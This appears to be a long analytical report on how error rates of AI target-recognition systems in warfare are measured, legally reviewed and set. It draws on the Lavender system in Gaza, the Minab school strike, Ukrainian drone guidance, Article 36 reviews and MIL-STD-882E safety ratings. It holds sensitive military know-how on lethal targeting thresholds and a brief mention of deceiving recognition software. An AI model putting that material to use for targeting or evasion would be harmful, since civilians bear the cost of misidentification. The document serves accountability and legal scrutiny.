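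The army also checked Lavender's accuracy itself. Its staff presumably judged affiliation from the same kinds of intelligence that Lavender used, so a misleading phone record could lead both to the same mistake. Affiliation with Hamas is also a broader category than fighter, since Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration. The sample did not cover militants whom Lavender missed. It was also taken at one moment, and the officers said that the score needed to mark someone changed later. The 10% figure leaves out relatives killed in a strike on a correctly identified man, as well as errors about where a person was.

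One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". If others worked the same way, human checks would have done little to lower the 10% error rate.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It did not publish the sample behind the 10% error rate, so outsiders cannot confirm that figure or produce a better one.

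### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury. According to the Associated Press, Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people were killed.

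The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. On 11 March the newspaper reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the school as a military target. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. According to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

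Later reports, which 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarised in a July letter to Hegseth, explain how the data stayed wrong. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database's automated replacement is years late.

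The military also had chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). US doctrine also includes target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder describes this step as optional and says it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

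The evidence points to outdated data and poor human checking. Nothing public shows that recognition software classified the school as a military building. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say the same. Both accounts date from March and rely largely on unnamed people, so they are good evidence but not a final finding.

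AI was in use around the time of the strike. Five people told reporters that both militaries were running operations with Maven (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases (Defense One, 2026). The wrong entry could therefore have reached a strike list through Maven, though nobody has publicly shown that it did. Accounts conflict on the role of Claude, the language model that works with Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

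The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that some critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign. The pace of the strikes partly supports this argument. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, more than 450 a day, and people checking that many may miss an old entry even if the software makes no mistakes. The argument is weaker for Minab because the site was fixed and had probably been on a target list for years, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

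Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software that compares old and new satellite images could have flagged the new wall. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison in the day or two before the strike, but it is unclear whether they did. An analyst had already noticed the change in 2019, and the platform had already flagged the data as old, so another alert could have saved the school only if somebody had acted on it.

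If testers had scored a recognition model against the target database in the Minab case, they would have marked it wrong for calling the building a school.

The investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but the senators were still asking for the report in mid-July. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had said he did not think the United States was responsible. The report is unpublished, so the public account still depends on leaks, satellite images and the work of outside groups.

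### Guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use AI on small attack drones mainly for terminal guidance, the last stretch of the flight. An operator picks a vehicle on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it when jamming or terrain cuts the radio link. The software follows a patch of the image and may never classify the vehicle.

The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report on autonomous warfare in Ukraine, where she wrote that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An improvement is plausible, since a drone that no longer needs a radio link is harder to jam, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in the same year that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed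 to reach their targets, which would put the starting point at 20–40%. If the hit rate started at 30% rather than 15%, reaching 75% would be a 2.5-fold increase instead of a fivefold one.

Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial. Units may give the more expensive guided drones to their best pilots or save them for easier weather, which would raise the hit rate even if the software didn't help. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to quote their best results. To measure the effect of the guidance itself, a unit would have to switch it on for a random half of its flights and count every launch, including the drones that crashed on the way.

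A better count of hits would still not measure misidentification. If an operator mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the drone destroys it, the strike counts as a hit. If the tracker jumps from a truck to a car beside it and the crew has lost its video, the crew may never find out. Ukraine keeps many strike videos, partly because units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange the points for equipment. But rewarding the destruction of Russian equipment gives crews no reason to submit video of a strike on the wrong vehicle, so the archive would be a poor sample of errors.

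Public evidence is also thin for software that does classify objects. Airwars says that the United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven, with mixed results, and that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where weather changes the landscape. Airwars does not define accuracy. The closest figure to a false-report rate from the war is the ten incorrect detections per square kilometre cited earlier, which counts the software's reports, not vehicles attacked.

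As long as a person chooses each target, that person will make most of the misidentifications. A high hit rate from today's drones is therefore no evidence that a drone choosing its own targets would choose correctly.

### Records that would give an error rate

The US military may be unable to tell which of its strikes used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later acknowledged killing a civilian.

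When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Even confirmation that AI was used would not have shown that the death resulted from a misidentification, because the software and the commander may have identified the car correctly.

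Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are meant to determine whether civilians were harmed, and a count of deaths does not measure how often targets were mislabelled. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, excluding deaths in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count would not include a mislabelled bus that nobody attacked or an empty ambulance destroyed by mistake.

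Staff cuts have made even this limited record harder to keep. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian harm programme in 2025. A former official told the Associated Press that cuts to a related office had stopped it from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

To estimate a field error rate, a force would need to keep, for every report the software makes:

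- the original image or video, with its time, place and sensor
- the model version, decision threshold, label and score
- what the operator decided, how long it took and what other intelligence was available
- whether a strike followed, and where it landed
- what the object turned out to be, in the judgement of someone who has not seen the software's label, with "unknown" as a permitted answer

NGA already attaches a standard disclosure to intelligence products made with AI. If that disclosure stayed with the target file through to the strike record, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

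The error rate can change considerably depending on how a report counts the "unknown" answers. Suppose software reports 400 vehicles as launchers, and investigators establish that 285 were launchers and 15 were other vehicles. Leaving out the unknown 100 gives an error rate of 5%. If all 100 were launchers, the rate is about 4%, and if none were, it is about 29%. An honest report would give that whole range, and the force could narrow it by investigating a random selection of the unknown vehicles, including some that nobody struck.

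Measuring recall requires records of the vehicles the software did not report. The force can't investigate all 19,600 of them, but it can save the records of a random 1 in 20 and have analysts identify those vehicles from other sources. Suppose later evidence shows that 360 of the 400 reports were launchers, and the analysts find 2 launchers among the 980 vehicles in the sample. That suggests the software missed about 40 launchers in total, and had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. But with only 2 launchers in the sample, the true recall could be from about 71% to 99%.

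## What Article 36 legal reviews examine

Lawyers must judge a new weapon before it has been used in war, so they depend on tests. When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. The words "some or all" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon with target recognition for open desert but forbid it in towns.

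### Who carries out reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a few are known to review their weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives a figure of fewer than 20, but it dates from 2019. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) draws on a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

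The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure it uses only lawful weapons. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions, which bind both countries, require states to review a weapon before fielding it, because states must "ensure respect" for the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar view. If Buchan and the ICRC are wrong, either government could end its reviews by changing its own policy.

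A state that buys a weapon abroad must review it itself rather than rely on a review by the seller or another state. The United Kingdom reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. A buyer cannot meaningfully review a target recognition system without access to its test data.

### The steps of a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, and a committee or a single official can carry out the review. For example, a munition that circles over an area, searches for missile launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval is clearly a new weapon, so the reviewer can go straight to the questions below. The steps follow Buchan's account, and the right-hand column shows where test data would help.

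| Legal question | Useful evidence from engineers |
|---|---|
| What is the weapon's normal, expected use? | The places, seasons, target classes and decision threshold in the test plan |
| Does a treaty specifically ban or restrict it? | Mainly the design of the warhead |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature, or does it break another general rule? | Error rates for the whole weapon, including errors with civilian vehicles |
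| In which circumstances would its use be unlawful? | Error rates for each set of conditions, with confidence bounds |

Reviewers consider a weapon's expected use, not its possible misuse, since a commander could aim almost any weapon at civilians. But a force can expect its enemy to try deception, so a reviewer should ask how the software performs against it. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport.

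Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require states to check how efficient a weapon is. Lawyers and buyers therefore look for different numbers in the same test report. A munition that misses half the launchers may waste money, but that does not make it unlawful, so the false-positive rate matters much more to the lawyer than the miss rate.

Few recognition systems would count as indiscriminate by nature. Software that labels 4% of ambulances as launchers could still be used lawfully against launchers in a desert with no ambulances nearby. Reviews therefore restrict these systems mainly through the conditions attached to an approval. Australia's guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, allows a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

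Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, and much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. With invented numbers, it might make no errors in 299 trials in the easy conditions and 3 in 40 in the hard ones. The upper 95% confidence bounds on the error rate would be 1% and 18%. The reviewer could approve the vehicle for use in the easy conditions and forbid its use in the hard ones.

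A condition based on rain or rough ground works because a commander can see these in the field, unlike a gap in the training data.

A legal condition can also add a capability that must be tested. Buchan says a reviewer should allow autonomous incendiary weapons to attack only structures or unoccupied vehicles. To comply, the software would have to tell an empty truck from an occupied one. A confusion matrix with classes for launchers, trucks and ambulances would not show whether it can do this.

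### What a lawyer needs from a test report

Buchan wants reviewers to understand how developers trained a system and what the test results mean, though reviewers do not have to be engineers. A report that gives only recall and precision is not enough. In the earlier test of 300 vehicles, the software misidentified 2 of 50 ambulances as launchers. Reviewers need to know that figure and that, with only 50 ambulances tested, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

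The test report also has to identify the model version, the threshold and the conditions the trials covered. If it describes only the model, the lawyer does not know how often the whole weapon would hit an ambulance. A US test report could follow the testing manual's list of metrics and still omit the false-positive rate, the number a lawyer needs most.

Buchan worries that even if a neural network distinguishes combatants from civilians very well in tests, without a technical explanation its success "may be more luck than judgement". A confidence bound limits the risk that a model passes by chance, but it does not show whether the model succeeded for the wrong reason, as the radar networks did when they relied on the background. Lawyers can check for this by asking for tests on new ground or with the vehicle removed from the image.

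Being able to explain a system's answers matters most when a force wants to use the weapon outside the tested conditions. If the trials closely match the expected use, good results are strong evidence even when nobody can explain each answer.

Buchan says technical experts must show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to reject it or limit it to defensive use, stable environments or direct human control. But lawyers have no agreed measure for these qualities. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, the British delegate said that "predictable" and "explainable" had no distinct legal meaning, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the words. A qualifier is more realistic than demanding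 complete predictability, but each reviewer would still have to decide how much is adequate.

### Software that only advises people

States disagree about whether they must review software that flags vehicles for a person but does not fire weapons. Buchan thinks they must if the software helps to choose targets. He relies on a definition of "means of warfare" that includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability, even if it is not a weapon. Under this definition, Lavender needs a review, but software for navigation or mapping terrain does not.

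The best argument for this view is that a person's approval may add very little. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender admitted as much. If lawyers had reviewed only the bombs, nobody would have had to consider Lavender's 10% error rate in a weapons review.

The United States takes a narrower approach and reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system's components to those with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Recognition software does not injure anyone by itself. The arguments for keeping the definition narrow are that the commander who approves a strike already has legal duties, and that a wider definition is hard to limit. A wider one would probably cover the planned replacement for the target database behind the Minab strike, even if the replacement contained no machine learning. After Minab,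 a legal review of such a database does not seem absurd, but the wider definition would give lawyers many more systems to examine.

The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor built into it. A state that reviewed only built-in parts would examine recognition software in a missile but not the same software on an unarmed drone that sends the missile its targets. Klonowska, a legal scholar whom Buchan cites, avoids this problem by arguing that relying on such software is at least a method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers.

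A new description of autonomous weapons could bring more advisory software under review. On 4 September 2026 the UN's expert group on these weapons adopted a report that describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator.

Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording excluded equipment that a weapon could fire without, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Under the looser wording, a sensor or analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply data to one, and Article 36 might then require a review. The group's chair said the new wording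 means the same as the old. Sari doubts this and says it is unclear whether states intended the broader scope.

The chair also recorded, in another United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use, so a drone like the Altius could be exempt from senior review and still match the group's description. However, the group adopted only a working description and did not amend Article 36.

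### Retraining and new theatres

Buchan thinks a modified system needs a new legal review only if the change is material. For example, he says defensive cyber software would need one if developers modified it to attack enemy networks, but a drone would not if developers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel.

If a drone's smaller processor forces developers to compress the recognition model, reviewers need tests of the compressed version to judge whether the change is material.

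British statements differ slightly on which changes to a weapon require further review. Buchan notes that in 2016 the UK Ministry of Defence said any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. The British delegate in Geneva asked for the duty to review to cover modifications with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Australia's 2024 guide goes further by extending reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

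The material-change test saves lawyers' limited time. Under continuing review, a developer who updates a model every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year. Most of them would find nothing, and reviewers might start to approve updates without reading the results. Supporters of continuing review can reply that nobody knows whether retraining has made a material change until somebody has tested the new version. If only engineers see the test results, they in effect decide whether the lawyers hear about a change.

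Lawyers could address most of both concerns by writing a trigger for another legal review into the first approval. For example, the approval could require engineers to test every new version on the same 200 stored images of ambulances, and to return it for legal review if it labels even one more of them as a launcher. They could release all other updates after their normal tests. The trigger would need similar image sets for other vehicles, because a version that does well with ambulances may do worse with buses.

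Triggers of this kind depend on the model having separate versions. A model that keeps learning during a mission changes continuously, so its test results may be out of date within hours. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. For target recognition, the simplest way to keep the test evidence valid is to freeze the model before each mission.

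An error rate measured in a desert is a poor guide to the error rate in a snowy town, so a weapon may need another legal review when it moves to a new theatre. One can argue, however, that the weapon is no longer "new" and that the commander's legal advisers can handle local conditions. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, which Buchan cites, wanted users and their lawyers to know which conditions a review had covered, so that they could tell whether a deployment needed another review or only ordinary legal advice. This is practical, provided the first review stated its conditions more precisely than "suitable for land operations".

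### Performance that depends on the place

Compliance with some of the most important rules, including distinction, depends on the facts of each attack. One objection is that a reviewer in an office therefore cannot judge compliance at all, because the reviewer, unlike the commander, does not know who is nearby or what the intelligence shows. On this view, the review should rule out weapons that nobody could use lawfully and leave the rest to commanders.

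The objection is weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets. Its commander chooses the area and the time but may be far away when the software labels a vehicle, and so depends on error rates measured beforehand. The legal review is one of the few points at which a lawyer can examine those rates properly.

Buchan takes a middle position in which the reviewer warns commanders where the weapon makes complying with the law harder, but does not decide whether a future attack will be lawful. He applies this to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks marked people to their homes. Its normal use puts families and neighbours at risk even if every identification is correct. He would have the review require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

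A reviewer can foresee where a system will be used when the setting is part of its purpose. Software that looks for launchers anywhere in a country is harder to judge, and the reviewer can responsibly approve it only for the kinds of places where testers have tried it.

### Connecting reviews to the test schedule

Because Article 36 applies from the study of a weapon to its adoption, a state can review in stages. Buchan expects a light review during study and a closer one during development. The continuing reviews that Australia favours add a stage in service. The work could line up with testing like this:

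| Stage | Legal work | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Study | List the protected people and objects likely to be present | None yet, but the list goes into the test plan |
| Development | Draft conditions and flag likely problems | Developmental tests, with results for each class |
| Adoption | Approve or reject, and set conditions and triggers | Operational tests of the whole weapon, using independent data |
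| Service | Review again when a trigger applies | Regression tests, monitoring and reports of incidents |

The first row may bring the most benefit for the least work. If lawyers ask at the start for ambulances to be tested, testers can include 299 of them in the plan. Asking a week before fielding would probably delay it or weaken the claim.

Buchan suggests that the review at adoption can be more streamlined if an earlier review found the weapon lawful. That may work for a new rifle, but it is risky for target recognition, because operational tests come late and are often the first to include real users and an opposing force. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets a better sequence, with a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

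Early involvement also has a drawback, because a lawyer who has spent three years helping to shape a weapon may find it harder to reject. A second lawyer could make the final decision, if the ministry has one with enough technical knowledge.

### What states have disclosed and agreed

States usually keep reviews secret for security reasons, so outsiders can rarely see what error rate a reviewer accepted or on what evidence. Governments that have shared information have mostly described their procedures. France has proposed that states exchange their procedures and define best practices together. The British delegate said in Geneva that voluntary exchange could build confidence in the standards states apply.

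The UN group's December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, review modifications with a significant impact, and test weapons with "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wanted these provisions to become legal rules and pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory.

In the final week of talks, delegates argued over whether the text should include the word "realistic". Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted it included, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. The British position is reasonable for situations that testers can stage on a range, but not for rare or dangerous ones.

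Hours before the group adopted its report by consensus, Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". It said it accepted the word only as a reflection of each state's existing obligations, and that the text created no new ones. Austria later said that the outcome was well below its expectations and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September meeting that prepared for the conference.

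At the November conference, states agreed to more talks, but opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states did not decide whether any future measures would be legally binding. If a treaty follows, then under Buchan's reading of Article 36, its parties would have to review the affected weapons again, including those already in service.

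## How an acceptable error rate is chosen

Lawyers, testers and senior officials need a limit to compare a weapon's measured errors with. Under US, British and NATO rules, the staff of each weapon's programme choose that limit. They can base it on safety engineering, on how well people do the same job, or on a judgement of how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target. These methods can produce different limits for the same weapon.

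### From a military need to a pass mark

A limit usually enters a programme as part of a military requirement and ends up as a number in a test plan. An invented munition that hunts for missile launchers might go through these steps:

| Step | Example | Who sets it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Stop mobile launchers from firing on a port | The military service |
| Performance requirement | Find 85% of launchers and attack fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles seen | The service |
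| Contract specification | 90% recall and a false-positive rate below 1% on the government's images | The programme manager, in a contract with the company |
| Pass mark | At most 2 errors with 628 civilian vehicles | The programme manager and the testers |

The 1% limit stays the same at every step, but a model can meet it overall and still have a much higher error rate on one type of vehicle. If only 10 of the 628 vehicles are ambulances, a model that misidentifies a fifth of ambulances and no other vehicles will pass the test about two times in three.

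Until 2025, a joint process above the service level, called JCIDS, identified and validated the capabilities that new weapons had to provide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chaired the council that ran it. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a Department of Defense memorandum of August 2025, requires the council to stop validating the services' requirement documents as far as the law permits. The vice chairman still has to approve most autonomous weapons, but may now review one whose error limit the council never examined.

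Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, contracts for major weapons must include measurable requirements for reliability and maintainability unless a manager justifies leaving them out. Reliability here means how seldom equipment breaks down. A recognition model that labels a bus as a launcher has not broken down, so a contract can satisfy this rule without limiting misidentification.

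Testers are supposed to help write the requirements. In its guidebook for developmental tests, the Department of Defense asks them to check that a requirement can be tested in practice as well as in principle. A limit of one error in a million ambulances could be tested only in principle, because supporting it would take about 3 million error-free trials.

The test plan is an agreement between the programme manager and the testers, under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). The plan lists the criteria a weapon must meet before each major decision, and the team updates it as the programme goes on or after a large change in funding or capability. These necessary updates also give a programme a chance to relax a pass mark after a bad result.

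Requirements have also become easier to change. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published under the department's new name in November 2025, favours buying systems that arrive sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement". It lets new "portfolio acquisition executives" adjust a system's features quickly to deliver on time and under budget. Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp* reports that they are also meant to have more authority to change requirements. An executive could use that authority to give up some range for earlier delivery, which is often sensible, but could also use it to relax a false-positive limit unless the service has barred executives from changing that limit.

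The requirements, specifications and test plans for particular weapons are usually not public, but the rules that govern these documents are. Outsiders can therefore find out who chooses an error limit more easily than what the limit is.

### Safety ratings

American programmes already have a method for deciding which accidents to tolerate. Engineers call it MIL-STD-882E, after the number of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), and the directive on autonomous weapons requires its use. Engineers list the hazards of a system and rate each one by how bad the resulting accident could be:

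- A catastrophic accident could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million.
- A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost $1 million to $10 million.
- A marginal accident could cost someone a day's work or more, or cost $100,000 to $1 million.
- A negligible accident would do less than that.

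They then rate how likely the accident is and look up the level of risk:

| Probability | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
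| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The bands are an optional example, but a programme has to record whatever numbers it uses.

A risk's rating determines who has to sign for it, and even a high rating does not forbid anything. Under the engineering instruction, the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, an official at the level of a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the right official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition openly leaves the choice to the official's judgement, which no calculation can replace.

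The officials in the middle of this chain are changing roles. In July 2026 the Air Force redesignated its executives as portfolio acquisition executives (U.S. Air Force, 2026). *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Hegseth calling each of them "the single accountable official". If they also start accepting serious risks, one person will be able to change a requirement, accept the resulting danger and take credit for early delivery. A representative of the weapon's users must agree to serious and high risks, which provides some check. But that person represents the troops who will operate the weapon, and the process includes no representative for people it might hit by mistake, such as those in an ambulance.

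The ratings are also coarse. The upper limit of the "remote" band is a thousand times its lower limit, so a weapon that kills a civilian once in 2,000 firings gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000. Engineers can also choose whether to count accidents per firing, per flight hour, per year or over the life of a whole stock. In an earlier example, a weapon fired on an ambulance about once in 50,000 engagements. Per firing, that chance is "remote" and the risk is rated serious. Over a stock of 1,000 single-use munitions, the chance is about 2%, which is "probable", and the risk is rated high. A programme could therefore lower its rating by choosing a different unit.

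The standard did not define civilian harm until it was amended in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the amendment, which also named civilian harm requirements among those that programmes identify and pass on to contractors. The change was meant to encourage features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. A contract could therefore include a limit on errors involving ambulances, but somebody has to write that limit first, and the Pentagon ended its civilian harm programme in 2025.

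More changes may follow, since DeLuca (2024) reports that a review found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was one possible outcome. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites MIL-STD-882E.

### Why software fits the ratings poorly

A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves. Software does not wear out, and most of it is written for one application. The Department of Defense therefore calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says that it cannot come from historical data. For software, programmes combine the severity of the accident with the amount of control the software has, and the result tells them how much checking to do:

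| Control | Example in target recognition | Work required if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A munition fires and nobody can step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; run in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | A munition fires unless an independent safeguard stops it in time | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | A person has to fire, and there are several independent checks | The same, without the code |
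| Influential | Software supplies information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; run in-depth safety tests |

"Semi-autonomous" means something different here than in the directive on autonomous weapons. If a programme skips the work for either of the top two rows, it must record a high risk, and the manager must then pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

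This is reasonable for a program that people wrote line by line. It suits a recognition model less well, because its code is mostly routine arithmetic and its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Reviewers could find every line correct in a model that mistakes buses for launchers. However, testers can show a recognition model a random sample of vehicles and count its errors, and an equivalent test is difficult with most software. The probability bands are therefore more usable for target recognition than the standard's general warning implies, as long as the sample resembles the vehicles the weapon will meet.

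An optional appendix offers another way to rate a software defect, by counting the barriers left between it and an accident. The risk is high with no barriers, serious with one independent safeguard or human action, medium with two, and low with three. Counting is quick, but an operator who rejects 95% of false reports counts the same as one who rejects 20%. Two analysts looking at the same blurred image are also not really independent.

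### At least as good as a person

British policy suggests that software could aim to do no worse than the person it replaces, a target many people find intuitive. This standard is easier than a probability band to explain to a minister, but a programme has to settle several questions before using it.

A human benchmark depends on who is being measured. Members of the public got 53% of the practice rounds right in the aircraft experiment described earlier, so software could do better than them and still be useless. Trained analysts also differ from one another. If ten analysts misidentify between 0.2% and 2% of civilian vehicles, software that matches their average will be worse than some of the people already doing the job.

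An analyst's error rate depends on time as much as skill. If an analyst misidentifies 0.5% of civilian vehicles when given five minutes and a second image, but 3% when given ten seconds, then software with a 1% error rate is more accurate than the analyst only in the second case. A fair comparison is therefore with what would happen without the software, given the time and tools people would actually have. For a munition that no radio link can reach, the alternative may be a barrage of unguided rockets or no attack, rather than a decision by an analyst.

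Testers then have to measure the error rates of both the analysts and the software. Suppose each has a true error rate of 1%, and testers want to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the software is more than half a percentage point worse. The analysts and the software would each have to judge about 4,900 vehicles, and software as good as the analysts would still fail the test one time in five. At a minute per vehicle, that is 82 hours of work for an analyst. Showing both the same images can reduce the number of vehicles needed if they tend to misjudge the same ones.

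Even when a model and human analysts have equal error rates, the consequences can differ. A hundred copies of one model make the same mistakes, unlike a hundred analysts, so one enemy trick can defeat them all. If software lets a force attack ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it will hit ten times as many of the wrong ones. The human record may also be unacceptable, as when people kept the school at Minab on a target list for years. Human performance is a good minimum standard, but a programme that stops there may accept errors it could easily have avoided.

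### The cost of a wrongful strike

Decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold directly. Let B be the value of a correct engagement and C the cost of a wrongful one, both compared with holding fire. B therefore includes the harm a launcher would do if the force left it alone. If p is the probability that the target is valid, the expected value of engaging is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Engaging is better than holding fire when this is above zero. That means pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

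p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, p must exceed 19/20, or 95%. Everything depends on the choice of C:

| C compared with B | Engage only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

C, the number of times worse a wrongful strike is than a correct one is good, cannot be measured in a laboratory. Two officers acting in good faith could choose 19 and 999, and the second would require a chance of error fifty times smaller. The formula makes this disagreement explicit, whereas a phrase like "acceptable levels" obscures it. Anyone who approves a threshold of 80% is implicitly treating a wrongful strike as only four times as bad as a correct one is good.

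For the same value of C, the acceptable false-positive rate depends on how common targets are. If C = 19B and a force attacks everything the software reports, it breaks even when there are 19 correct reports for every false one. With 90% recall, a false-positive rate of 4.7% is low enough if 5,000 of 10,000 objects are targets. If only 10 are targets, the rate has to be below 0.005%, about a thousand times lower.

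C also depends on what the object would be if it weren't a launcher. Suppose two vehicles are each 96% likely to be launchers, but the first would otherwise be an empty lorry (C = 5B) and the second an ambulance (C = 100B). Attacking the first has an expected value of 0.76B and attacking the second has an expected value of −3.04B, but a threshold on the launcher score alone would give the same decision for both.

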